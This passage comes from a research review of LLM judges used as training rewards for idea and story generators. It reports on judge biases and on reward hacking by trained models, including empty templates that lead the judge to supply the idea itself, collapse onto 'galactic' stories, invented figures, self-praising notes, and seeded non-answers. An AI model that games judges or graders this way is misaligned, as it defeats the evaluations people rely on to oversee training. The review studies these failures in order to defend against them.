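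*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found little support for familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, which was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selected texts and how severely each judge scored. But authorship labels did change scores. Judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when it was correctly labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was falsely attributed to another author. A tournament should therefore remove authors' names, though this won't help if the judge can recognize the writing without a label.

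A judge's ability to recognize its own text also can't fully explain why it might favor a sibling model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favor models that behave like them, and evidence linking low perplexity to higher scores. Similar training could produce both effects. Familiarity remains a possible cause rather than an established one, because the results on it conflict.

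### An advantage the generator doesn't have to find

A generator can exploit a preference for padding only after it has written some longer drafts and they have won. A generator from the judge's own family can benefit from self-preference with its first draft, because its usual phrasing, structure and assumptions already match the family's. A generator from another family would have to find out by trial and error what the judge favors.

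A small advantage of this kind can greatly change the makeup of an archive. Suppose half the entries come from the judge's family and half from a rival family, and the ideas are equally good. In each round, the program pairs entries at random and replaces each loser with a new idea from the winner's family. If the judge's family wins 55% of its matches against the rival, it will hold about 73% of the archive after ten rounds and 89% after twenty.

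If judges favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar, the bias is a problem even when one model writes every draft. GRPO cancels a fixed bonus for the judge's own family, but not a bonus for predictable text, because some drafts are more predictable than others. The most predictable draft in the group would get the largest bonus, and training would make such drafts more common, which is the opposite of what a novelty reward is for. The damage might be limited to style, since a writer can describe an unusual idea in ordinary words, but if the idea itself is harder for the judge to predict, the judge could penalize that too.

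Co-Scientist is exposed to some of these effects because Gemini models both write and judge the hypotheses. Scientists can enter their own hypotheses in the tournament, where a Gemini judge compares them with Gemini's. In one evaluation, Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings than experts' "best guess" answers to 15 difficult research goals. Self-preference may explain part of that result.

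A judge's preference for its own model family is less likely to explain Co-Scientist's lead over other AI systems. Co-Scientist also beat two Gemini models working alone, which should have had much the same advantage. When Gottweis and colleagues used four models as separate judges, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, all four ranked Co-Scientist first. But the judges ranked only machine-written answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out a general preference for machine writing over human writing.

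Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it. The vote was at least as accurate as each judge alone.

### Length preferences differ between judges

Soumik's padding test, published in April 2026, used 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was meant to add no facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It ranges from −1, if the judge always chooses the shorter answer, to +1, if it always chooses the longer. A judge that chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the shorter 16%, and otherwise called a tie, would score +0.44. A score of zero can mean that the judge always calls a tie or that it chooses the longer and shorter answers equally often.

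The last column below converts each score into the Elo advantage a padded idea would eventually have over its shorter version, if the judge judged ideas the way it judged these answers and a tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Length preference | Eventual Elo advantage for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +85 |
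| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −42 |

With Llama as the judge, a generator could gain more by padding an idea than by improving it enough to win two matches in three. With Claude, cutting words would help slightly. The standard error on fifty pairs could be as large as 0.14, which is too large to settle the smaller differences. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers might therefore be chance, but the results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be.

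Soumik also gave the judges complete answers alongside versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that tended to reject padded answers usually favored useful extra detail. Co-Scientist can improve a hypothesis by adding detail that fills gaps in its reasoning. A hypothesis improved this way may deserve to win, and a strict length penalty would discourage such additions as well as padding.

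Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded versions, so the two Gemini judges may have preferred them partly because of their own family's style. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama showed the strongest preference for the padded versions. The judges were also choosing the better answer rather than the more interesting idea, and extra explanation may seem more useful in an answer than in a pitch.

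Formatting had a larger effect than length. When two answers had the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown over plain prose was +0.76 on the same kind of scale, Claude's was +0.68 and Llama's was +0.40. GPT-4o was again nearly neutral at +0.10. On 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for the four other judges. A generator can easily exploit this preference, but a simple safeguard is to have a program strip the formatting before the judge reads the text.

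Length is harder to standardize. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which Gottweis and colleagues cite for their debate method, reports that debaters' Elo ratings rose with the number of words in their arguments, and recommends strict word limits. A limit restricts how much padding a generator can add, but the judge still favors longer arguments below the limit.

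Designers have to measure the direction of that preference for each judge, because newer models in the same family may behave differently. The five language models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested all penalized padding. A designer could take a few hundred ideas, create a padded version of each that adds no content, and have the judge compare the two versions in both orders using the tournament's prompt. A model other than the judge should write the padding, and people should check that it hasn't made the ideas clearer or more specific.

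## Training an idea generator against a judge

Co-Scientist's models aren't trained on the judge's verdicts, but Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator that way in *Debate as Reward*. They report what it learned and how the training went wrong.

### A reward for resembling accepted papers

The generator was a version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and the training data came from papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote a research question that stated the problem without hinting at the solution. The generator read the question and proposed eight ideas. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each idea with the paper's abstract, which the generator never saw. An idea scored 1 if its core method matched the abstract's and 0 if it didn't. A variant of GRPO, meant to stop long outputs from having extra influence on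 training, updated the generator.

Suppose the hidden paper is about sorting screws by sound, and the question is "How can a robot sort small parts that look alike?" A proposal to listen to the parts earns 1, while a proposal to use magnets earns 0, even if it is newer and works better.

This reward therefore measures resemblance to accepted work, not novelty. Salimi and colleagues chose it because they think language models detect similarity better than novelty, and they acknowledge that it may favor ideas close to well-known literature.

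The choice also affects which tricks raise the reward. Claiming to be first should help little, because the judge has an abstract to compare the idea with. Length and vagueness may help more than they would with an interestingness judge. An idea that lists five mechanisms has five chances to include the right one, and a vague idea contradicts few abstracts. Under the final judge's prompt, an idea counted as a match if some of its main parts agreed with the abstract and others differed.

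### What the generator learned

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 judge prompts and read the generator's outputs as they went. They found ideas that were far too long, full of specific but irrelevant detail, or too vague to mean much, as well as outputs that were only placeholder text. They say when the placeholder text took over, but not when the other failures appeared or under which prompts.

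They describe the weaknesses of each type of judge, which they tested on 177 examples. Each example had a research question, an abstract and a generated idea, and seven experts decided by majority vote whether the idea matched. *Precision* is the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, and *recall* is the share of deserving ideas that received it. The published figures imply that about 56 ideas matched and 121 didn't, which gives the approximate counts in the last column.

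| Judge | Reported weakness | Precision | Recall | Undeserved rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a model | Swayed by length and shared vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Embedding similarity | Very sensitive to the cutoff | 0.58 | 0.69 | 28 |
| Checklist of the method's elements | Exploitable by meeting only part of the list | 0.80 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Keyword overlap | Misses deeper differences between ideas | 0.79 | 0.23 | 3 |
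| Simulated review of novelty | Open to manipulation of apparent novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Two debating analysts and an evaluator | Rejects many deserving ideas | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

The simulated review is the closest of these to an interestingness judge. It first checked that an idea was on topic and specific, then assessed its novelty as a conference reviewer might. Salimi and colleagues report that this stopped some exploits but introduced "novelty-manipulation artifacts". They give no examples, so it's unclear whether the generator had learned to claim novelty, coin new terms or do something else.

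### How an empty answer earned full marks

In the strangest failure, the generator wrote phrases such as "... your answer here ..." where the idea should have been. It earned the reward as follows:

1. The judge received the research question, the hidden paper's abstract and the generator's empty template.
2. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.
3. While reasoning, it treated the template as something to complete and supplied the missing idea itself, with the abstract in view.
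4. It compared its own idea with the abstract and found a strong match.
5. It gave the generator a reward of 1, so training made empty templates more likely.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training questions), then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The rise would have looked like a breakthrough on a graph, and Salimi and colleagues discovered the exploit by reading outputs that had earned full marks.

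The set-up probably made the exploit easier to find. The generator's published prompt includes a template with bracketed notes in place of the content, so copying the template was an easy mistake. Real matches were also rare. If one empty template earned 1 and seven real attempts earned 0, the group's average was 0.125, so the template scored 0.875 above average and each real attempt 0.125 below. The published settings also turn off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. An exploit that is rare at first but nearly always rewarded tends to spread slowly at first and then quickly, which fits the late rise.

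Other judges could share this weakness if they are given the right answer, write text before deciding and don't separately check that the generator has answered. Keyword overlap and embedding similarity don't share it, because neither can fill in a missing idea. A judge that returns only a probability seems less vulnerable, since it writes no text that could complete the answer.

An interestingness judge usually has no hidden abstract, so the empty-template trick should work much less reliably, but a milder version could still succeed. If a proposal promises "a surprising physical cue that reveals each screw's material" and never names the cue, the judge might fill in a cue itself, such as sound, and credit the proposal for it. OMNI-EPIC's judge may have done something similar when it accepted a construction site whose excavator was a cyan ball.

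Salimi and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the judge. Their published prompts for the analysts include an instruction not to invent an idea when the text is only a placeholder, but the evaluator's prompt doesn't. The instruction doesn't clearly cover half-finished ideas, such as one that relies on "a suitable alignment mechanism". An ordinary program could reject empty templates before any model reads them, but judging whether an idea actually describes a mechanism takes some understanding of the idea.

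### Whether perfect precision means the judge is safe

In the final judge, two analysts break down the idea and the abstract, compare the methods in the two texts, and respond to each other. An evaluator then gives the verdict. A version with one analyst had a precision of 0.906, while the final version gave no undeserved rewards in any of five runs.

Salimi and colleagues reasonably put precision ahead of recall, because rewarding a bad idea teaches the generator to produce more like it, while missing a good idea loses the generator one chance to learn.

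But with a recall of 0.30, the judge accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas on each pass. Even with all 17 accepted correctly, up to about 16% of the ideas it rewards in the long run could be undeserving, at the 95% confidence level. Repeating the test five times showed that the judge is stable on these ideas, but it didn't add new ones. A version with three analysts had a precision of 0.962, which is roughly one wrongly accepted idea short of perfect. A judge can also reach perfect precision by rejecting almost everything. An earlier four-role version, tested without its evaluator, had perfect precision but accepted only about two ideas.

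Salimi and colleagues also used the same 177 examples to compare prompts and designs throughout development. After more than 50 attempts, the winner's score probably partly reflects how well it happened to suit those examples. A new set, written by a generator trained against the final judge, would be a better test.

The judge also scores far more outputs in training than in a test. With 2,476 questions, eight ideas per question and 15 epochs, it gives about 297,000 verdicts. Suppose the judge wrongly rewards one in every thousand ideas that don't match. A test with 121 such ideas would show no such error 89% of the time, yet training could give almost 300 undeserved rewards. Those rewards would also make similar outputs more common, so the error rate would rise.

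The fixed set included exploits from earlier runs, which makes it much better than a set of ordinary ideas. It can show that the judge resists tricks the researchers have already found, but it provides little evidence about tricks that a generator would find only by training against this judge.

The results of training are better evidence about the judge than the 1.00 figure. Salimi and colleagues trained the generator four times and report no new collapse. On 30 open research questions, experts gave its ideas an average of 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model. Effectiveness rose from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. Some of the gain came from selection, because the trained model chose the draft it considered most novel out of ten. Without that selection, an automated evaluation on questions from ICLR papers still rated the trained model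 higher for novelty, by 4.14 to 3.77. The final judge was therefore good enough for useful training of this length, but these results don't show that further training against it would be safe.

### Separating advice from reward

*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent reward hacking by dividing the judge's work between two models. The generator, another 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a structured summary of the papers that a hidden target paper cites. It drafts an idea, receives criticism from a comment model and revises the draft. A separate reward model reads the old draft, the new draft and the target paper's real idea, then scores both drafts. The reward for the revision is the increase in score. This run also rewards resemblance to existing research, at least in part.

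Fan and colleagues argue that the generator can't gain by echoing the comment model's phrasing, inserting high-scoring keywords or padding its answer, because the comment model doesn't set the reward. That rules out gains from phrases that affect only the comment model's output, but keywords or padding can still raise the reward if the reward model is biased toward them, because it reads the generator's text. The generator doesn't need comments to discover those biases, since Lin Li and colleagues found better-scoring abstracts using only the scores.

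Fan and colleagues' experience with length supports this objection. Although they had separated the two models, they noticed that an idea's length influenced the reward model, so they added a penalty for ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000. The penalty limits padding and should also stop bare placeholders, but a longer idea could still score higher between those limits.

Rewarding improvement creates another possible exploit. If the reward model always gave the same draft the same score, the rewards for two revisions would add up to:

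(second score − first score) + (third score − second score) = third score − first score

If the reward is the gain in score from first draft to last, a generator that starts at 3 and finishes at 7 would earn 4 points, while one that starts at 6 and finishes at 8 would earn only 2. A generator could therefore raise its reward by writing a worse first draft. Fan and colleagues found that the trained model's later drafts beat its first drafts, but that could reflect better revision, weaker first drafts or both.

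Weak starts can't explain all of the improvement, because the final ideas were also better than the untrained model's. A panel of five language models judged them more novel in 80.5% of comparisons. Experts did so in 69% of decided comparisons in law, 80% in education and 92% in biotechnology, though each expert figure rests on only 12 to 15 judgments. These results are good evidence that the whole training method helped. They don't show that using separate models to comment and reward blocked keyword or padding tricks, because the main experiments include no run in which one model did both. A direct test would train both versions with the same reward model and length limits, then compare their padding and use of favored keywords.

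### Rewarding novelty more directly

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, came closer to training on an interestingness judge's verdict. Their generator, called AI Night-Scientist, receives the title of a research grant and can search papers, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption before writing a proposal. GPT-4.1 divides the proposal into separate ideas and compares them with retrieved papers. The reward is:

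reward = (distance from earlier work + feasibility + relevance) / 3

The program averages distance and relevance over the ideas, so adding another middling idea doesn't raise the score. It scores feasibility by the least feasible part of the plan.

For the evaluation, GPT-5.1 reconstructed a reference proposal for each grant from the funded project's abstract, reports and papers. GPT-5.1 also judged whether the system's proposal or the reference was more original, and a model trained to predict citations judged which would have more impact. The table shows how often each system beat the reference.

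| System | More original | More predicted impact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Night-Scientist 8B, rewarded for the final proposal | 56.3% | 29.9% |
| Night-Scientist 8B, also rewarded for intermediate steps | 61.6% | 26.2% |

The gains are large, and some possible biases would have reduced them. GPT-5.1 was the judge and also wrote the references, so a preference for its own text would have put Night-Scientist at a disadvantage. But when judging originality, GPT-5.1 was given the published paper closest to each proposal. If the search could return papers from the funded project itself, the reference would have looked less original than it was. Direct comparisons avoid that problem, and in them Night-Scientist beat GPT-4.1 on originality 87% of the time.

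It is less clear what the generator learned, because GPT-4.1 supplied the reward and GPT-5.1, a newer model from the same company, judged originality. The two models may share biases that training exploited. In a small check, GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on originality 72.4% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. The originality scores therefore reflect human opinion to some extent, but the generator could still raise them in ways that people wouldn't endorse.

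One published proposal for improving online lectures suggests what this might look like. The version with the extra reward for intermediate steps proposed "Progressive Content Enactors", virtual teachers that make deliberate mistakes for students to catch. Kargupta and colleagues considered this the most novel of the four proposals they compared. But it also included a "Layered Semantic Transformative Stack" and gave precise figures for improved retention, though the research hadn't been done. Such inventions could increase the reward, since emphasizing evidence raised review scores in the rewriting experiments. A single example can't show that training caused the inventions, but counting coined terms and unsupported figures before and after training would be a simple test.

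A designer could instead calculate novelty without a judge. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes a GRPO run that rewards an idea when its embedding is far enough from those of related papers. This reward does not specifically favor praise, but odd vocabulary or a change of subject might also increase the distance. The only other part of the reward is a format check, so it does not score feasibility or relevance separately.

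*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao et al., 2026) combines a judge's opinion with evidence from a hidden paper. It separately trains one model to find a gap in the literature, one to suggest a solution and one to write the proposal. If an output passes validity checks, its main reward is the average of three scores: the judge's rating of its quality, its agreement with the hidden paper, and the overlap between its citations and the paper's. The judge considers specificity, significance, feasibility and evidence, but does not score novelty separately.

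Training raised the three models' rewards by 10.1, 10.7 and 10.5 points out of 100. When Liu and colleagues recombined the models, the full system's proposals gained only 1.9 points in judged novelty and 0.4 in quality, while their specificity fell from 80.6 to 77.9. Two annotators compared proposals for 50 papers and chose the trained system's more often than the untrained one's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

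This result isn't necessarily reward hacking, because the models may have become better at matching the hidden papers' choices and citations, which they were explicitly rewarded for, without producing proposals that readers liked much more. But it shows that a ten-point rise in reward can be weak evidence of better final ideas, even when the reward includes more than a judge's opinion.

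## Training story writers on a reward for what readers like

Most idea generators trained so far got at least part of their reward for matching a hidden paper. A story has no paper to match, so its reward has to come from an opinion of the story itself. This makes story writing a closer test of an interestingness reward, although readers also like stories for being funny, moving or well written.

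Two kinds of model can supply the opinion. A *trained reward model* has learned from thousands of choices between pairs of texts, and usually returns a number without explanation. A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, as GPT-4o did in OMNI-EPIC. Rewriting the prompt can change a prompted judge's criteria, but changing a trained reward model's criteria takes new data and more training.

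### How every story became galactic

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to write short stories. They used LitBench, a collection of story prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts with data on which stories people preferred. A reward model trained on those preferences scored each story. They trained the Qwen model for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, and at each step it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

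The team also tested saved versions of the writer on an outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where GLM 5.2, a prompted judge, scored 96 stories on 22 criteria. The reward kept rising during training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the last step.

Baldo and colleagues then gave the final model 971 prompts that it hadn't trained on. Almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about.

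GRPO can produce this sort of collapse from a modest preference. Suppose the reward model gives one extra point to any story with a galactic theme, and the 16 stories in a group are otherwise equally good. This run subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by the spread, so the advantages would be:

| Galactic stories in the group | Advantage of each galactic story | Advantage of each other story |
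|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 |

At first, training strongly promotes the one galactic story. By the end, it barely promotes galactic stories but strongly discourages the one story that is different, which makes the collapse hard to reverse. The reward model scores each story separately, so the hundredth galactic story gets the same bonus as the first.

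Baldo and colleagues didn't add the word to a finished story and score it again, so it isn't clear whether the reward came from the word, from space settings or from high stakes. The writer model's private reasoning changed too, although the reward model scored only the story. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. Perhaps naming the forum helped the model write what the forum's readers like, but the mentions could also have become more common without helping.

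An interestingness judge that reads one story at a time would also miss repetition across stories. A judge that also sees earlier stories, as OMNI-EPIC's judge sees archived tasks, could give another galactic story a low score, but seeing the repetition may not be enough to make it do so. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to counsel patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. In one version, the reward model could see the counselor's earlier replies in the same conversation, yet the counselor's score on an outside benchmark still rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. This is only indirect evidence about archives, because that reward model wasn't trained to reward novelty.

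### Fifteen patterns and the steps at which they appeared

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties while the writer is training:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories and their rewards.
2. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring stories share and describes it as a penalty. The program adds at most one penalty per check, and only if the flaw appears in stories for at least two prompts.
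3. A smaller prompted judge checks every new story against the active penalties.
4. The program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies.
5. It drops a penalty once none of the sampled stories triggers it.

In the story run, this produced 15 penalties, one of which entered the list twice:

| Step | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles |
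| 15 | Garbled words and stray foreign characters |
| 25 | Stories well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 30 | A string of confrontations that all make the same point |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to planetary or cosmic scale |
| 45 | Excessive length again, now over 2,500 words |
| 50 | Sentimental endings that continue after the story is finished |
| 55 | Characters who lecture each other on philosophy |
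| 85 | An invented society that stands for a single emotional lesson |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | An opponent who gives in after one short speech |
| 100 | A hero who spends decades building a worldwide movement |
| 110 | Characters or things whose names change partway through |
| 135 | A twist that turns the hero's guilty act into a noble one |
| 175 | Fake logs and official documents inserted into the story |
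| 180 | One revelation after another, with no pause |

The steps show when each penalty entered the list, which may be long after the writer started using the pattern. If two patterns appeared together, the penalty for one of them could only be added at a later check. GLM may have reported length sooner because its instructions named length inflation as a typical problem.

The penalties also changed what the writer learned. Circular dialogue lowered the reward by half a point from step 10, and excessive length did the same from step 25. The writer may have turned to later tricks because the earlier ones had stopped working. We therefore can't tell from the list in what order a writer trained on the reward model alone would have discovered them.

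A flaw in high-scoring stories did not necessarily raise their scores. The reward model may have given higher scores for pseudo-profound dialogue, but it probably just failed to penalize garbled words in stories that scored high for other reasons.

The evidence on length goes beyond a single date. The program dropped the length penalty when the sampled stories stopped triggering it, and had to restore it by step 45. Five of the 15 descriptions explicitly list padding or excessive length as a fault, though the model that wrote them had been told to look for it.

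In the counseling run, the first penalty, at step 5, was for telling patients that they had reached an important insight before they had said so themselves. Penalties for praising what patients said also appeared in two later counseling runs. The available tricks depend on the task, since a story has no patient to flatter. Someone pitching an idea can't easily flatter the judge either, but can exaggerate the idea's importance. Of the story patterns, inflated stakes look the easiest to copy in a pitch. Just as a story can have its hero transform society, a pitch can claim that a screw-sorting robot "could transform how machines perceive the physical world."

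### How much the penalties helped

The writer trained with penalties scored higher on the outside benchmark, even though the reward model gave its stories lower scores. The last column gives the average reward model score over the checkpoints tested late in training.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
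| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

By the formula Motif used to relate scores to preferences, a gap of 1.26 means readers should prefer a typical story from the unpenalized writer about 78% of the time. The benchmark ranked the penalized writer higher.

The team could have recovered 4.1 points of the 5.7-point difference in final scores by keeping the best version of the unpenalized writer. But they could identify that version only because they had a benchmark outside the training loop, and a search for interesting ideas may not have one.

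The size of the improvement is less certain than the decline without penalties. GLM wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, so the penalized writer had trained to avoid things that GLM marks down. GLM played no part in training the unpenalized writer, so this overlap can't explain its decline. Two other judges confirmed the benefit of penalties in counseling, but Baldo and colleagues don't report the same check for stories.

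They also tried to repair the counseling reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. The new reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A counselor trained on it soon learned mostly different tricks, including one-word replies.

### Writing followed by a note on how good it is

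*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained reward models on writing requests, mostly in Chinese. One gave each text a single number. The other read two texts, wrote criteria and a critique, and then scored both. The second is close to a prompted judge because it follows written instructions, but it was also trained on human preferences.

The writer trained on single-number scores began adding explanations of how well its text met the request. The table gives average response lengths on a creative-writing test, with a writer trained only on example answers for comparison.

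| Training | Whole response | Added explanation | Explanation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model giving a single number | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Reward model comparing pairs | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Example answers only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The two reward-trained writers' responses differed in length by 580, and most of that difference (359) came from explanations of the writing.

One published request asks for a message that comforts a heartbroken friend through food metaphors, without mentioning the breakup. A writer trained on single numbers labeled its message as emotionally intelligent, then added an analysis saying it balanced empathy with respect for boundaries. A writer trained on comparisons gave only the message. But when asked for a farewell card to a cat, both writers added notes on their design, and the one trained on comparisons listed more points.

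It's unclear why the comparing model discouraged these additions. It was instructed to mark down answers with unnecessary information, which might be enough to explain this. But Jia and colleagues also used a different training algorithm with it and trained it on much less preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions or the pairwise format.

The reward model that led to more self-justification predicted human preferences better, matching them on 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, against 57.5% for the comparing model. Those pairs came from ordinary texts, where long self-justifications were probably less common than they became in training. Accuracy on existing stories or ideas is therefore weak evidence that an interestingness judge will be safe to train against.

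The single-number reward also led to some unreadable responses. The writer trained on it scored 2.83 on Jia and colleagues' own evaluation model, compared with 3.84 for the writer trained on comparisons. But it scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automatic scoring, by 8.87 to 8.29. An outside benchmark can thus miss reward hacking, which makes the falling scores in the "galactic" run more convincing than a rising score would have been.

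The human evidence is less decisive. Jia and colleagues had people compare 166 pairs of responses from two models, both trained on example answers before reinforcement learning. The model trained on comparisons won 28, lost 18 and tied the other 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Self-justification seems likely to carry over to interestingness rewards, where it would be harder to remove. A program can often cut a note that follows a finished story, but a pitch is supposed to explain why the idea matters, so the self-praise is in the same sentences as information the judge needs.

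### A prompted judge can push length either way

*RLAR* tested a prompted judge against several trained reward models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, proposed a system that selects or builds a different reward for each task, and compared it with using one reward throughout. They trained two models on mathematics, code, translation and chat, and measured how the average length of their outputs changed:

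| Reward | Kind | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyLlama | Trained, gives a number | −4% | −21% |
| SeedX | Trained, gives a number | −41% | +7% |
| SkyQwen | Trained, gives a number | −12% | +12% |
| SkyCritic | Trained, writes a critique | −30% | −35% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | +33% | +37% |

GPT-5 was the only reward that made both models write substantially more, and Feng and colleagues list verbosity as one of its remaining loopholes. Still, some of the added length may have been useful. The Qwen3 model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, graded against an answer key, rose from 32% to 92%. The Llama model improved on the same test but got worse at harder mathematics and at LeetCode programming problems, so the benefit of its longer outputs seems less clear.

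None of this was story writing, and a good explanation of a mathematics problem may need more words than a good description of an idea, so the percentages aren't reliable forecasts for an interestingness judge. They do show that replacing a trained reward model with a strong prompted judge doesn't remove the pressure to write more.

In Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, the prompted judge rewarded short outputs instead. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to write stories of up to 4,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash scored each story on a detailed list of strengths and flaws:

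story score = strengths − flaws + bonus − penalty

The judge could add as many as 100 points for strengths and remove as many as 151 for flaws. A shorter story has fewer sentences in which to contradict itself or use a cliché, so it could earn an inflated score. The judge also didn't know the requested length. Rajendhran and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a floor of 0.15. A story a quarter as long as requested kept half of its reward, before a separate length penalty.

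This correction seems to have worked within the lengths used in training, where the finished model's stories averaged 99% of the requested length. For requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, they averaged only 72%, down from 88% before training. A remaining preference for short stories might explain this drop, but so could the program's cap on output length during training.

The scoring method may therefore matter as much as the judge. Subtracting points for each flaw encourages a generator to write less. OMNI-EPIC's judge could accept a task for meeting any one of five conditions, which encourages a generator to write more, since each added claim is another chance to meet one.

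### Purple prose under a detailed rubric

Another side effect of rewarding strengths was purple prose, writing so ornate that it distracts from the story. It appeared when Rajendhran and colleagues optimized models for qualities such as a distinctive voice and vivid scenes. The team added overwrought language to the list of flaws, but this flaw improved less clearly during training than most of the others.

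Human readers still noticed it in the finished model's writing. In one story, a hacker on a first date describes the conversation as a network connection with "zero packet loss." An automatic judge gave the story 18 out of 20 for voice. One reader found it interesting but too full of jargon, and the other got little sense of the date or where it took place.

The training did improve the stories overall. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and GPT-5.4, which hadn't supplied the reward, also scored them much higher. Training on a prompted judge's scores can evidently give a model's stories something readers value while also making the model overdo its style.

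Rajendhran and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash compare stories from different models, and it ranked the trained model's stories above its own. They take this as evidence that self-preference didn't distort the ranking, but the trained model had been trained throughout to write stories that Gemini 3 Flash would judge favorably. When GPT-5.4 scored stories on the same benchmark, it gave Gemini's 75.0 and the trained model's 70.3. But GPT-5.4 put the trained model slightly ahead when it used Rajendhran and colleagues' own list of strengths and flaws, so the trained model's advantage doesn't depend entirely on having Gemini as the judge.

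These results don't establish that prompted judges resist collapse better than trained reward models. The POLARIS writer produced about 6,400 stories during training, while the writer that came to use "galactic" in nearly everything it wrote produced about 102,400. The POLARIS writer also had a human-written story in every group as an example of good writing, which may have kept it from drifting. Its scores, like the other writer's reward, were still rising when training stopped, so the run was too short to show what a prompted judge would reward after 16 times as many stories.

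## Predicting which flaw is exploited first

Baldo and colleagues' list of 15 story patterns couldn't show which weakness a writer finds first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict the first exploit before training started. They used mathematics problems, so a hidden program could check every answer and detect when a judge had accepted a bad one.

### Exposure

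A pattern can earn a reward only if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues measure both before training. A pattern's *propensity* is the share of the generator's outputs that show it. Its *false-positive rate* is how often the judge accepts the pattern when it deserves rejection. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

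Suppose the generator writes 256 outputs per training step. A pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that appears in one output in 10,000 and that the judge accepts 95% of the time earns one reward about every 40 steps. Someone who audited only the judge would consider the second pattern the worse flaw, although the generator would rarely be rewarded for it.

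### Seeding the patterns

The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 kinds of non-answer that earlier work had found judges sometimes accept. These include bare punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, fake system messages, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. They measured each judge's false-positive rate for each kind by submitting it as the answer to 471 problems.

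Only 19 of the generator's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the patterns, too few for it to exploit one in a run of this length. So the researchers raised the propensities before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by non-answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the generator and rotated the percentages so that every pattern had each one once, and propensity didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted the pattern.

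There were 36 main runs with seven judges, which ranged from half a billion to 35 billion parameters:

- 24 runs combined four judges, a hard and an easy set of problems, and the three versions of the generator.
- 9 runs tested three more judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs used a generator without any seeded patterns.

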